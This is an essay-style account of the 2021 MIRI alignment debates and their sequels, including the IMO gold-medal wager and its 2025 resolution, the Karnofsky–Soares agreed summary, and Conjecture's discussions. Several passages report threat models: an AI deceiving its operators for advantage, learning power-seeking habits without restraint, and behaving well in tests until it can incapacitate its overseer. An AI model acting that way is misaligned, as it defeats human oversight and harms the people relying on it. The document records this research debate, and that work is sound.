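Ngo must have written the passage by the AMA in early March 2022, but its original date is uncertain. It is in neither his document of 25 September nor the log of 4 October. He had considered following the advice himself. In his comments on the 14 September log, he said he might write down his own best understanding of consequentialism when he had a few spare days, hoping a different angle would help, and he invited drafts from anyone else who tried.

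Inhabiting a view is harder than passing the paraphrase check of 8 September, because a person can restate an argument to its holder's satisfaction and still be unable to apply it to a new case.

In the same comments, John Wentworth, who shared Yudkowsky's feeling for such theories, gave an example of applying one. Bacteria can often turn substance A into substance B and back again. Doing both at once wastes energy, so a bacterium should suppress one of the reactions, depending on which substance is more plentiful. Expected utility theory extends this to any number of reactions. One should be able to assign every substance in the cell a value such that the cell suppresses any reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products.

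Wentworth had seen no experiments on this, so he offered it as an advance prediction. He expected any exception biologists found to have some hidden benefit for the cell. If they looked for a benefit and found none, that would be strong evidence against the theory. Ngo appears to have replied that the example was very useful, and that collecting more like it was one of the most promising ways to bring other people's understanding of consequentialism closer to Yudkowsky's. The prediction doesn't address whether AGI will be dangerous, but it gave Ngo the kind of evidence he had been asking for since September.

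The advice has a weakness that follows from something else Ngo wrote in the same comments. He pointed out that people have "deep" theories linking AGI to capitalism and many other things, and that such theories are usually flexible enough to fit almost any outcome. A person could inhabit one of those theories too and would soon rederive its conclusions. Someone who takes Ngo's advice therefore still needs predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

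Soares described the remaining disagreement differently. After the debaters had finished on 4 October, he named two big cruxes:

- Whether "deep generality" is a good concept. This includes whether it quickly makes AI systems dangerous, and whether the systems people build will acquire it before weaker ones have ended the period of danger.
- How easy it would be to end that period with politics or harmless AI systems alone.

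Soares thought that progress on the question about politics had to wait until Ngo had thought more about governance. Ngo had just said that his next step was to find concrete governance plans he was excited about, and that this would take quite a long time. The log ends with Soares's message, so it doesn't show whether either debater accepted his list. But Ngo's change of mind in September was about governance, which suggests that Soares was right to include it.

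### The dispute about a "mainline"

Vaniver had quoted Ngo to ask about something else, the way Yudkowsky seemed to think. To Vaniver, Yudkowsky seemed to have a coherent picture of the world and to speak from his mainline, or most likely future. Other people often seemed to say things that were merely "not absurd", as though they had checked each sentence but not fitted it into a complete picture. Vaniver wondered whether Yudkowsky was just better at putting his picture into words, really thought differently, or used narrow models like everyone else but was more confident that they applied widely.

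The exchange that had bothered Vaniver was about COVID. Yudkowsky treated the pandemic as an example of general government failure. Ngo said it also showed how wary people are of new technology, which might lead them to oppose AI. He said he wasn't predicting this, but pointing out that Yudkowsky chose the pessimistic interpretations. Vaniver objected that in a world so wary of technology, governments would have stopped research that makes viruses more dangerous. Ngo replied that the opponents of technology are powerful but not very rational, and that they had won a ban on that research, but it didn't last.

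In the AMA, Ngo doubted that Vaniver's impression revealed much, because other people's remarks look fragmentary both to someone who knows more than they do and to someone who is overconfident.

Christiano said that he too had a complete picture, which seemed to him to answer a much broader set of questions than Yudkowsky's. His answers were probabilities, whereas Yudkowsky sometimes declined to answer because the future is hard to predict. Christiano didn't think "mainline" was a good way to describe such beliefs except in unusual cases. He thought that he and Yudkowsky differed moderately in how they think and a great deal in how they communicate, because of different skills, tastes and standards for discussion. He also thought Yudkowsky was "overselling" his way of thinking about the future.

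Shah gave a similar answer. When he said "maybe X happens", he meant that X happens in a fair share of the futures he considered possible. He had a mainline for whether rain would wet the pavement, but he saw no reason to have one for something as uncertain as the future of AI. He thought keeping one hypothesis and discarding the rest was such an obviously bad way to reason that he suspected he had misunderstood the proposal.

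Shah added that some of his statements aren't forecasts. For example, he might say that people with unlimited ability to inspect an AI could make it safe, just to establish that good enough oversight would solve alignment. Vaniver disputed this, partly because people might still want the wrong things or fail to cooperate. Shah was surprised, since he had meant only the technical problem, but Vaniver hadn't found that obvious. This misunderstanding arose in a discussion of why people misunderstand each other, and a single question would have prevented it. Vaniver promised to ask more often whether someone meant a more limited claim.

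Soares thought Shah was answering the wrong criticism. He wrote that nobody was denying that a person can consider several scenarios and assign them probabilities. His criticism was that people usually keep track of many scenarios by listing their properties, and then forget which properties exclude each other. For example, someone who claims to be picturing a number that is both even and odd can't support the claim by showing that 14 is even and 7 is odd, because they have to produce one number that is both.

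Vaniver had once made this mistake with Arrow's impossibility theorem, which proves that no method of ranking candidates from voters' preferences can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. Vaniver didn't believe the theorem until a comment required writing out a complete voting rule that met these conditions, which turned out to be impossible.

Soares said almost nobody visibly performs this check on hopeful stories about AGI. If Shah had thought through at least one good outcome in great detail, Soares strongly recommended describing it to Yudkowsky the next time they talked, and expected this to bring some progress. Someone else in the AMA asked Ngo, Christiano and Shah for much the same thing. The person who answered, evidently Shah, shared a document he had written a few years earlier at CHAI, a research centre in Berkeley. He warned that it didn't fully answer the question, because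 it focused more on what happens before any AI could kill everyone. It also contained little about how intelligence works, which he considered the more important disagreement.

Wentworth then defended the check in a way that didn't require believing in a single future. An engineer who has written down several conditions for a system can look for one example, even an unlikely one, that meets them all. If there is one, the conditions are at least consistent, and the example shows what they leave open. Shah agreed this was very useful but wouldn't have called it a mainline.

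Vaniver, who had taken the word "mainline" from Yudkowsky, was willing to define it as the scenario a person considers most likely, even if its probability is low. Shah replied that by this definition he had sometimes been speaking from his mainline, and otherwise from one of his ten or so most likely scenarios. He also thought he had given a fairly concrete answer every time someone asked for one. Much of the dispute had been about what "mainline" meant, but Soares's request for one complete, hopeful story was still unmet.

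Christiano doubted that asking for a mainline would settle much. He guessed that Yudkowsky believes in strong regularities that hold in every plausible future. When someone describes a hopeful scenario, Yudkowsky looks for the feature that breaks a regularity and calls it improbable. The other person knows that any detailed scenario is improbable, and takes the feature for one more incidental detail. A detailed story could still help if Yudkowsky said which regularity it breaks, because the two could then argue about that regularity. Christiano called his account "a bit of a guess", but it explains how Shah's concrete answers could fail to change Yudkowsky's mind.

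### Yudkowsky's account of why explanation failed

Yudkowsky mostly blamed a lack of experience. On 14 September he wrote that the typical person in effective altruism has never discovered an unexpected order in things, or used a simple generalisation and seen it hold in new cases. On 4 October he worried that people need "some life experience with actual discoveries" to feel the force of such abstract arguments. In November he told Shah that people might learn his critical insight only through experience that is very hard to get. The insight was that any consistent story about how an AI works inside will be less hopeful than a forecast made by freely combining the features one wants it to have. Shah said he didn't understand why that would be true.

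Wentworth recognised the problem because he had tried to teach a similar idea. He knew of no fast way to do it, so he recommended courses in physics and economics and practice at finding new uses for what they teach. He also praised Ngo's patience, because it is extremely frustrating to be told repeatedly that you're missing something you can't see. Yudkowsky seconded the praise and called Ngo "an innocent bystander" to remarks that weren't aimed mainly at him. Some of Yudkowsky's explanation may have failed because he was answering other people.

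Yudkowsky also had a reason not to explain what AGI requires. Ngo had called his silence on this a big sticking point, and asked on 29 September, and again at the start of the 4 October session, how they could proceed without revealing dangerous information. Yudkowsky said that stating a theory of how to build AGI harms the world if the theory is true and makes a bad argument if it is false.

Yudkowsky argued that the details don't matter, because learning anything specific about how the first AGI uses computing power would make people trust comparisons with the human brain less. They could therefore change their estimates without learning any specifics. Ngo gave his own views as a counterexample. He used to find it fairly compelling that AI would take off because humans had, but studying how humans diverged from chimpanzees had made him less convinced. Yudkowsky replied that AI has other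 advantages, such as the ability to run more and more of it. Ngo said that looking into the details had made him believe this less too, since it was hard at the time to improve a trained neural network by giving it more computing power.

Soares stepped in to say that Ngo was asking Yudkowsky either to withdraw the claim or to clarify it. Yudkowsky said he didn't know how to make the argument for exactly what Ngo cared about, and had only meant to show one way past the dilemma. Yudkowsky had no general argument to offer, so the failure wasn't all due to Ngo's inexperience.

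The appeal to experience may be correct, but people who lack the experience can't check it. A commenter on the 14 September log advised people in Yudkowsky's position to trust their intuitions and assume they aren't crackpots. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky should do this, but he was asking what outside observers should believe when they don't have time to acquire the intuitions. He thought they could fairly ask for evidence that the intuitions track reality.

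In those comments Yudkowsky said that it would take a series of essays to explain how his kind of theory differs from Newton's, and that he didn't have time to write them. One reader urged him to reconsider. Ngo expected little from such essays, because Yudkowsky had already written a great deal about how to think and far less about specific problems in AI safety. He preferred Yudkowsky to correct particular mistakes in alignment research until people had seen enough examples to generalise. Ngo cited Yudkowsky's admission that he hadn't realised, when he wrote his early essays, that practising a way of thinking is harder than learning the theory.

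As of October 2026, none of the four appears to have published a later assessment of how well they understood one another. Other people continued to look for the crux. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, an essay from about June 2024, traces most of its author's known differences with Yudkowsky to a single disagreement, and gives Yudkowsky a 10–20% chance of being basically right about it.

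## Turning the disagreement into predictions that can be checked

Christiano wanted a test that didn't require him or Yudkowsky to accept the other's account of their disagreement. In a November 2021 comment on one of the published logs, he offered to bet with Yudkowsky on any topic in AI, science or technology. He wanted Yudkowsky "to make some real predictions, on the record", so that in five years they wouldn't both be claiming with hindsight that events had supported them. Christiano said he would take Yudkowsky's views more seriously if Yudkowsky forecast about as well as he did on questions where they differed. Ngo also asked for advance predictions, but to test a concept rather than Yudkowsky's skill as a forecaster.

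### Why the near future was hard to bet on

Yudkowsky expected "business as usual until the world starts to end sharply" and Christiano expected smooth growth throughout, so both would forecast the next few years by extending current trends. They had already spent a fair amount of time on Discord looking for an earlier point where their predictions differed.

Christiano doubted that his and Yudkowsky's predictions overlapped completely. He argued that Yudkowsky, who kept citing surprises such as AlphaGo as evidence against gradual progress, ought to expect more surprises than Christiano did. He imagined five startling events, each of which Yudkowsky gave a 20% chance and Christiano gave 5%. If the events were independent and none happened, the evidence would favour Christiano by (0.95 ÷ 0.80)⁵, or about 2.4 to 1. The test required specific events, and the two disagreed about who should name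 them. Yudkowsky suggested that Christiano write up his view of the next five years and let others object, while Christiano thought it was Yudkowsky's turn to say what he would bet on.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also cared about different measurements. Language models had been getting steadily better at predicting text, and GPT-3 roughly continued the trend, but Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody could tell from the trend which new abilities would appear. Christiano was happy to forecast revenue, jobs or any existing benchmark. He was sceptical that Yudkowsky's view predicted much if Yudkowsky couldn't propose any measure.

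Machine translation looked for a while like a promising subject for a prediction. Christiano guessed that it was worth about $100 million a year and would grow at a rate closer to twofold than tenfold a year. Yudkowsky's model allowed large jumps in the number of users, but was much less clear about whether anyone could charge a lot for it. He asked whether Christiano expected the number of users to grow gradually too. They didn't settle on a quantity to predict, and Yudkowsky concluded that they were still "just drawing images about the future", which he considered a lot better than having none.

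### The growth bet, from proposal to abandonment

The two men clearly disagreed on one question. Christiano's 2018 essay defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. When Yudkowsky read this on 14 September 2021, he wrote that he was happy to argue that no such four-year period would occur, provided that an AI consuming the solar system in a few days counted as the one-year doubling. In the scenario he thought most likely, growth would stay at about 5% a year until everyone suddenly died.

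In November Yudkowsky listed huge increases in output as a sign that Christiano's view was right. He raised the four-year doubling again in the comments on Christiano's later post about the Olympiad, along with two other events that he thought Christiano should consider more likely than he himself did. These were average programmers earning $10 million a year and somebody spending $10 trillion on training one AI model. Christiano didn't expect many programmers ever to earn that much, or anyone to spend $10 trillion on a model until after humanity had faced the risk from misaligned AI, so only the doubling was left as a possible test of their disagreement.

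Christiano gave roughly a 25% chance that real growth would exceed 10% a year for four consecutive years before 2045 because of automation, and not because of, for example, recovery from a pandemic. This is easier to achieve than the doubling in his essay, because four years of 10% growth multiply output by only 1.46, and doubling it in that time takes about 19% a year.

Yudkowsky would have had trouble collecting on the bet. He would have to wait until 2045, unless the end of the world came to look too close for four years of growth to fit in first. Christiano found it unsatisfying to pay out at that point on somewhat arbitrary conditions. A later deadline would raise Christiano's probability but make it even harder for Yudkowsky to win. Christiano thought a better version probably existed, but the two didn't agree on one in the thread.

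### The Olympiad wager

The one forecast that became a well-known wager came from a question about theorem-proving. Yudkowsky suspected he was more optimistic about it than Christiano, and asked him what AI theorem-provers shouldn't be able to do within five years. Christiano named the IMO Grand Challenge, a public challenge to build an AI that wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students, who get four and a half hours on each of two days to solve three problems worth seven points each.

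Christiano first put the chance of a gold medal by the end of 2025 below 4%. Someone mentioned that Metaculus forecasters gave about 8%, and Yudkowsky doubled that figure to "at least 16%". Christiano then looked through past exams, found that four correct solutions were enough for gold more often than he had remembered, and raised his estimate to 8%.

In February 2022 Christiano, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, set out two conditions:

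- **Gold medal:** an AI built before the contest is able to win gold at the 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025 Olympiad, under the Grand Challenge's time limits and similar rules. Christiano gave this 8% and Yudkowsky 16%.
- **Hardest problem:** under the same conditions, an AI solves the hardest problem at one of those contests. This means problem 6, unless problem 6 is geometry, or problem 3 is combinatorics and problem 6 is algebra, in which case it means problem 3. Christiano gave this 4%, and Yudkowsky gave no figure.

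Yudkowsky's 16% was originally his probability of the "technical capability existing by end of 2025", and both men ignored the Grand Challenge's requirement that the AI be open-source. A bronze or silver medal would earn Yudkowsky nothing, since Christiano considered those much more likely. The post mentions no money, and the stake was what Christiano called "epistemic credit", meaning how much weight people should give each man's forecasts.

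Commenters disagreed about whether an AI would first solve the hardest problem or win gold. One would have bet on the hardest problem, because the organisers choose problems that are hard for people, and some of these are easy for a machine. Another, who had served on the jury of a Romanian mathematics competition, thought gold was much more likely. They argued that an AI could solve the geometry by brute calculation and get the remaining points from the easier problems, while being nowhere near able to solve a hard combinatorics problem.

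### What happened at the Olympiads

In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points out of 42, enough for silver, but took up to three days on some problems. They solved problem 6, but under Christiano's rule problem 3 counted as the hardest, because it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. No AI solved problem 3. Without that rule, the time limit would have been the main obstacle to meeting the second condition that year.

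Before the 2025 contest, Christiano commented on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a play-money prediction market about the wager, to explain how he would judge the result. He would give no partial credit for incomplete solutions. A company could grade its own AI if the grades looked defensible, but it couldn't make a hundred full attempts and report the best one.

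OpenAI announced its result on 19 July 2025, and Google DeepMind followed two days later. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, collects both companies' statements. Each company's AI solved problems 1 to 5 and scored 35 points, the threshold for gold. OpenAI said its model had worked in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access, and that three former medallists had graded the proofs. Gregor Dolinar, the president of the IMO, confirmed Google's score.

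The mathematician Terence Tao warned that such results are hard to compare when the companies don't disclose their methods in advance. A team that submits only its best attempts, or stays silent after failing, looks much better than it would under ordinary conditions. This is a stronger objection to OpenAI's result than to Google's, because Google took part officially and the IMO's graders marked its work. Google's result alone therefore met the gold-medal condition. According to Manifold, the market closed on 9 December, and a commenter on the wager post reported that it had resolved "yes" with Christiano's confirmation.

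Neither company's AI met the hardest-problem condition. Problem 6 in 2025 was combinatorics, so it still counted as the hardest problem under Christiano's rule, and neither AI solved it. Only six of the 630 human contestants got full marks on it, according to Willison, a software developer who covered both announcements. Mowshowitz called the bet's outcome "not super clear cut" because Christiano had mostly doubted that an AI would solve the hardest problem. That describes Christiano's broader view fairly, but he had given a separate probability for the gold medal, and Yudkowsky won on that prediction.

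### How far this should move an undecided observer

Suppose an observer starts out thinking Yudkowsky and Christiano are equally likely to be the better guide. Yudkowsky gave a gold medal a 16% probability, and Christiano gave it 8%. Because Yudkowsky's probability was twice as high, a gold medal would move the observer's odds from even to 2 to 1 in his favor, raising confidence in him from 50% to 67%. Christiano called this doubling of the odds one "bit" of credit.

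A failure would have been much weaker evidence, because both men expected one. The ratio in Christiano's favour would have been 0.92 ÷ 0.84, or about 1.1, which is roughly an eighth of a bit. The table compares the final figures with Christiano's first estimate and with a more cautious rule that a commenter suggested.

| Basis for the update | Confidence in Yudkowsky after a gold medal | Confidence in Yudkowsky without one |
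|---|---|---|
| Final forecasts, 16% and 8% | 67% | 48% |
| Yudkowsky's 16% and Christiano's first 4% | 80% | 47% |
| The commenter's factors, 1.05 and 1.005 | 51% | 50% |

The commenter thought that a factor of two was far too strong, since neither man had put much effort into the question. Christiano largely agreed. He said that a factor of two is right for weighing two forecasters by their record, but the bet compared a few hours of each man's thinking, which is imperfect evidence about their models of AI. He moved the advice to double Yudkowsky's weight into a footnote and added that it would be reasonable not to change one's view much.

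Other forecasts in the same thread support his caution. One commenter gave 30% and, when asked why, cited "just an intuition" that the task would be easier than most people thought. By the same arithmetic, that commenter gains a factor of 1.9 over Yudkowsky, almost as much as Yudkowsky gains over Christiano. Another thought most people working in deep learning would have given more than 16%. Christiano admitted this made him uneasy about the bet, because he would have preferred Yudkowsky to hold the more unusual position. Someone could easily have beaten Christiano on this question without sharing any of Yudkowsky's theory of intelligence.

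Christiano was right to consider the hardest-problem condition unlikely, but this doesn't change the comparison because there is no forecast from Yudkowsky to compare with his.

### Why it says little about alignment

We could learn about alignment from a gold medal only if we had a reason to expect the medal more if alignment is hard than if it is easy, and neither man gave one. An AI can write correct proofs whether or not people can control its goals. In the 2021 debates, Yudkowsky had said he could accept an AI proving the Riemann Hypothesis before the world ends.

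Christiano said in advance that the wager was mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. He thought it had little bearing on deep facts about intelligence, because he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar theorem-proving methods. It also couldn't test whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, since few people had invested in theorem-proving.

He did expect a gold medal to change his mind about timing and speed. It might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. He expected somewhat smaller changes if an AI won gold without being able to solve the hardest problems, which is how an AI did win gold.

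These estimates bear on alignment indirectly, because a hard takeoff would leave less time to fix mistakes. For example, someone who thinks a hard takeoff makes catastrophe 30 percentage points more likely, and who raises their probability of a hard takeoff by Christiano's full 20 points, should raise their estimate of catastrophe by six points. But that increase depends on a prior belief about how takeoff affects alignment, which the Olympiad doesn't test.

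### What people said about the result

Shortly before the 2025 contest, Christiano wrote on Manifold that public progress in mathematics over the previous four years had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected. He attributed his very low first estimates to overrating the difficulty of a subject he knew well, and to Yudkowsky choosing the question on which they differed most. He had also expected that if an AI did win gold, it would be a more traditional theorem-proving program, probably in a year when 28 points or fewer were enough. Instead, general language models reached the 2025 threshold of 35 points with proofs written in ordinary prose.

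*We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, argues that the medals revealed little new ability. Five of the problems were easy or medium by the ratings of Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, and the sixth was far harder than anything an AI had solved. Only one other exam since 2000 had been so lopsided. Epoch AI thought the real achievement was reliability, since each model had a single submission and left no logical gaps in five proofs. But it was comparing the medal-winning models with systems from earlier in 2025. The result was still surprising by both Christiano's and Yudkowsky's 2021 forecasts, since even Yudkowsky's figure implied that failure was more likely.

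As of October 2026, Yudkowsky doesn't appear to have published a verdict on the result, and neither he nor Christiano appears to have said whether the search for bets was worth the effort. In November 2021 Christiano didn't know whether betting was a good use of time, but he thought it more promising than continuing to argue, which he called "incredibly slow going". When he published the terms, he wished they had more bets.

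After the 2025 result, a commenter on the wager post wrote that they had "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were". Yudkowsky had worried about this in 2021, when he asked which part of Christiano's model ruled out a sudden success in theorem-proving. He thought giving the reasons for their forecasts in advance would help other people a lot. Christiano had no trend to point to and relied mainly on his sense of which problems were hard, so the wager tested his judgement of Olympiad problems more than his theory of takeoff.

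## Choosing a different format

The Olympiad wager recorded two probabilities but very little of the reasoning behind them. In late 2022, Karnofsky and Soares started with the reasoning instead. They took one argument they disagreed about, wrote down their reasons in a form both could accept, and then looked for observations that should change either man's mind.

### The agreed summary by Karnofsky and Soares

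Soares had read drafts of Karnofsky's blog series on AI risk and told him that they left out a key difficulty of alignment. Karnofsky wanted to understand it, so they discussed it at length on Slack. Karnofsky then summarised the exchange in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (2023), and they revised the summary until both were "reasonably happy" with it. He thought they had probably spent more time on the summary than on the exchange, which made sense to him because trying to state a view briefly often reveals misunderstandings.

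In 2021 Soares asked Ngo for a paraphrase three times and got only one. Karnofsky wrote a far longer paraphrase of Soares's argument and marked who held each view. He also printed Soares's reactions section by section, such as "Seems broadly right to me!" on the points where the two agreed. Soares broadly endorsed the account of his argument. He said he wouldn't use the same words in quite the same ways, but he let them stand rather than asking for changes one word at a time, as Yudkowsky had done with Ngo.

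Karnofsky doesn't mention the 2021 conversations in this post, so his choice of format shows how he preferred to work, not what he thought of their format.

The two men tested the argument on an imaginary AI, which Karnofsky designed to be simple and unusually safe. In his scenario, developers scale up GPT-3 about a thousand times, and the model becomes capable of first-rate alignment research just by learning to predict text. They then give it about ten rounds of reinforcement learning to make it act exactly like a particular researcher, called Alice. Both men agreed that a fully faithful imitation of such a person should be safe. If this method had at least a 20% chance of producing an AI that was both safe and powerful, Karnofsky would think humanity might get lucky with more realistic methods. If the chance was 10% or less, he would expect to need some big advance.

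Soares thought the method would almost certainly fail, for two reasons. The first is that the model would need general habits to do new research, and those habits serve almost any goal, including goals that nobody intended. When Alice reaches a problem nobody has solved, the model can't predict her next step from earlier examples. It has to learn habits such as working out what she is really trying to achieve, gaining knowledge and options, and removing obstacles. Without them, it would work aimlessly, perhaps decoding a neuron that Alice had already finished with.

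His second reason is that good behaviour is harder to learn than these habits. The model needs to avoid what Karnofsky calls "pretty obviously unintended/dangerous actions", even in situations very different from its training. Alice doesn't murder people for their money, but someone who secretly wanted to turn the world into paperclips wouldn't either, because murder would be a bad way to do it. The model can therefore predict her behaviour without learning why she behaves well. Soares also expected the AI to correct mistakes in its general habits, because it would notice that it wasn't gaining power or options, but he saw nothing that would correct mistakes in its restraint.

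Karnofsky named two possible cruxes, one for each reason. He thought a realistic amount of training might be enough to teach an AI to avoid egregious actions. He also thought an AI could do excellent alignment research while being "dumb in many ways" and not very reflective. He suspected the second crux mattered more, because if Soares was right about reflection, the AI would end up in such strange situations that Karnofsky would trust its restraint much less.

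### What would change either man's mind

Karnofsky suggested that Soares should reconsider if AIs trained roughly as they were in early 2023 did really useful alignment research while still seeming silly in important ways. He listed about a dozen existing papers and posts as examples of useful work. To meet his standard, an AI would have to be the top contributor to something about as impressive as the 20th percentile of that list, without relying on a weird trick. Karnofsky would move towards Soares's view if work as interesting as an average article in *Science* or *Nature* often had an AI as its lead author, but AIs produced nothing comparable on alignment.

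This test is more specific than anything Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed on about the path to AGI, but it has the same weakness as their search for a measure. Soares was less optimistic about getting a clear signal, because people had often put their hopes in alignment research he considered obviously hopeless. Karnofsky admitted that if he found an AI's papers impressive and Soares didn't, both would feel vindicated. He had no similar test for the other crux, because Soares expected the AI's restraint to fail only in exotic situations.

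Karnofsky came to understand this line of argument through the exchange, and he now saw it as a plausible way for alignment to turn out very hard. But he wasn't sure that his probability of catastrophe had changed at all, because he had expected to come across some argument of about this strength.

Soares was about 85% confident in his claim. Karnofsky could imagine someone reaching perhaps 70% after thinking about it in much more detail, but he wrote that he broadly didn't trust Soares to have thought about it as well as Soares believed he had. When Karnofsky asked where the confidence came from, Soares described a game in which one player proposes a way for the AI to go wrong after training, and the other names a situation in the training data that would have corrected it. Soares had in effect been playing both sides himself, and he suspected this was "a frustrating answer".

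Yudkowsky's appeal to experience had also been frustrating because readers couldn't check it. Soares's game at least has rules other people could follow. One commenter asked to see him and Karnofsky play a few rounds, and another wanted a group to play it for a while and write up the results.

### What readers got from it, and what they still found unclear

The 2021 logs had left unclear how much a pessimist's conclusion depends on the argument under discussion. Soares addressed this in a note he added to the agreed summary, saying that his near-certainty of doom doesn't come from near-certainty about claims like this one. He thinks there are many separate ways to fail, and this is only one of them. Shah had asked Yudkowsky for this kind of information in November 2021. One commenter had already read Soares's comparison with a laser, but hadn't known how important he considered such examples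 until reading Karnofsky's post.

A LessWrong curator recommended the post, calling it possibly the best public write-up they knew in which two people search for a shared crux. They praised how Karnofsky labelled the views and tried to describe Soares's position as Soares would. Another reader said they had never before seen anyone question Soares concretely enough to show where his intuitions came from, but they still wouldn't trust the story without working through it themselves.

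The summary also left several points unclear:

- **Reflection:** One commenter took Soares to mean that cutting-edge research requires so much self-examination that a researcher might go crazy, and couldn't tell whether he meant all science or only alignment. Soares had added a footnote saying that he meant developing new concepts and ways of thinking.
- **The older argument:** Karnofsky found the new argument much more reasonable than earlier ones based on coherence theorems, which connect consistent choice with pursuing a goal. A reader thought the two made the same point, and someone else asked which theorem this reader had in mind.
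- **Dangerous habits:** Another commenter suspected that the argument slid from "some" generally useful subgoals to "worrisome" ones.

A third commenter clarified the idea of reflection with an example from research. They had spent several weeks trying to prove a result and then become convinced that it was false. The next step was to ask why they had wanted the result and how else to get the same benefit. An AI that does this with its instructions might look for loopholes when it finds that it can't carry them out as written. The commenter still gave the argument much less weight than Soares did, because they considered this step a less central part of research.

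In a long review of Karnofsky's post, apparently written around January 2025 because it mentions OpenAI's o3 model, the reviewer concluded that neither side had "a slam dunk case". The reviewer couldn't see why Karnofsky expected an AI to learn restraint easily, and thought the question about reflection was mostly "a battle of intuitions". A summary that both sides agree on can be fair to them and still leave out reasons that neither managed to put into words.

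It is also long, at more than 5,000 words, but Karnofsky put a short version at the top, so a newcomer can get the main point in a minute. That was not possible with the first 2021 log.

The revision added Karnofsky's objections, which are missing from Soares's original notes. MIRI published the notes in March 2023 as *Truth and Advantage*, with minimal editing, because months had passed and Soares didn't expect to produce anything better. In them, he argues that an AI can often achieve its aims better by deceiving its operators, and that a capable AI will tend to discover this fact. He compares it to an AI whose trainers want it to believe that the Earth is flat. Once it understands shadows and trigonometry, it can work out the planet's circumference from two cities in Egypt. The example is memorable, but Soares was responding to a draft that his readers couldn't see, and he apologised for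 this. Karnofsky had told him that the problems were "kinda orthogonal" to the point of the draft. A reader would have to go to the agreed summary to learn what the two men disagreed about.

### Conjecture's two-hour discussions

Conjecture, a London start-up working on alignment, modelled its own discussions on the 2021 series. It wrote in a February 2023 retrospective that it had begun hosting them at the end of 2022 "following the success of the 2021 MIRI Conversations". It wanted people to state their positions in public so that they would find it harder to shift those positions later, commenters could catch mistakes, and the next round of arguments would have a better starting point.

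The participants agreed on a topic, which was "How hard is Alignment?" unless they chose another. They then typed to each other for about two hours in a private Slack channel, with a moderator when possible. Conjecture planned to publish cleaned-up transcripts with summaries, but it let participants clarify what they had said, remove sensitive material, or refuse publication. The 2021 debaters had expected publication from the start, and MIRI's editors removed only some names.

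Paul Christiano's discussion with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture on 11 December 2022 is an example. Both had sent lists of topics by email. Christiano began by saying that Alfour probably knew his views better than he knew Alfour's, and that he had only "a vague sense" of Alfour's pessimism. Alfour soon gave his case in three lines, saying that there is a race to build AGI, that alignment is hard in ways people are bad at dealing with, and that there isn't much time to improve. This outline let Christiano ask about one part at a time. Yudkowsky had given Ngo no such outline in their first session.

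Christiano asked whether the "race" meant too little investment in alignment, unwillingness to slow down, or something else. He expected alignment to get 5–50% of total investment, and Alfour expected 1–5%. But Alfour was more worried that funders can't tell which research is good. Christiano predicted that Alfour would keep dismissing investments as not real alignment work, so comparing percentages would hide their actual disagreement. Christiano suggested discussing particular methods instead.

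Christiano and Alfour's transcript appears below a summary of well over 1,500 words. Shah and Yudkowsky's 2021 log also opened with summaries, but they covered the earlier debate with Ngo. The new summary makes one misunderstanding much easier to follow by presenting it as a short series of questions and answers. Christiano hoped to use one AI to judge another's plans, and Alfour kept asking how the judge could keep up with a planner that learned new techniques. It turned out that Christiano meant both AIs to share the same data and much of the same network.

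It is less successful as a statement of cruxes. One section is labelled a recap of them, but its points are mostly Alfour's worries, a clarification by Christiano and something they agreed on. Alfour feared that an AI which is safe by itself would become part of a larger system that isn't, and both accepted that an AI with even a "pencil and paper" can think in ways that the AI alone can't. Neither man says in that section what would change his mind. They came closer to stating a crux when they discussed warning signs. Christiano thought AI companies would slow down if an AI behaved well in a test until it was smart enough to incapacitate its overseer. Alfour doubted that laboratory results would persuade them, and expected an AI in the real world to wait until it could win.

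Conjecture had "mixed feelings" about the project and paused it. The discussions took a lot of time to organise and hold, although participants and moderators found them enjoyable and valuable. Four people had taken part, one each from ARC, DeepMind and OpenAI, and one working independently. When the retrospective came out, Conjecture was about to publish two of the discussions, with Christiano and John Wentworth. The DeepMind discussion was awaiting approval, and OpenAI had strongly recommended that its researcher not publish. Conjecture thought it lacked the status to get enough people involved, and encouraged someone with more status to try.

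The retrospective also blamed employers for many of the refusals, but the comments weaken this explanation. The participant from DeepMind said the editors still needed to tidy the transcript and it hadn't yet gone to the relevant people at the company. This person thought it was mostly inaccurate to say that DeepMind discouraged them from discussing AI risk. When a reader asked about the other organisations, Conjecture replied that the people at Open Philanthropy, the FTX Future Fund and MIRI hadn't been interested at the time, and that people at Anthropic had stayed out because of its strict rules on public communication. Conjecture conceded that the post had "over generalized".

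Conjecture therefore stopped mainly because of the cost and the difficulty of finding people who could publish. Its retrospective contains little criticism of typed debate itself. The right to refuse publication probably made it easier for employees to take part, but it meant that Conjecture could organise a discussion and end up with nothing to publish.

### A list and a reply

In June 2022, Yudkowsky and Christiano set out their views in separate posts, without an organiser. On 5 June, Yudkowsky (2022) published *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. Two weeks later, Christiano (2022) published his own list, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, partly in response.

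Yudkowsky explained in his preamble that he had tried several times to write a well-organised list and failed. He said that people have different reasons for hope, so each wants a different point answered first, and some get upset if he starts with another. In 2021 he had tailored his answers to Ngo's questions. This time he settled for "a poorly organized list of individual rants" because the alternative was publishing nothing. The list takes about 36 minutes to read.

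Christiano began his reply with 19 points of agreement. He agreed that AI systems could take power in an abrupt coup, that there may be no clear warning beforehand, and that humanity could respond in a totally unproductive way. In 2019 he had been "50-50" on whether people would rise to the challenge, and COVID lowered his confidence. Readers of the 2021 logs had to piece together these points of agreement from an argument that was mostly about takeoff.

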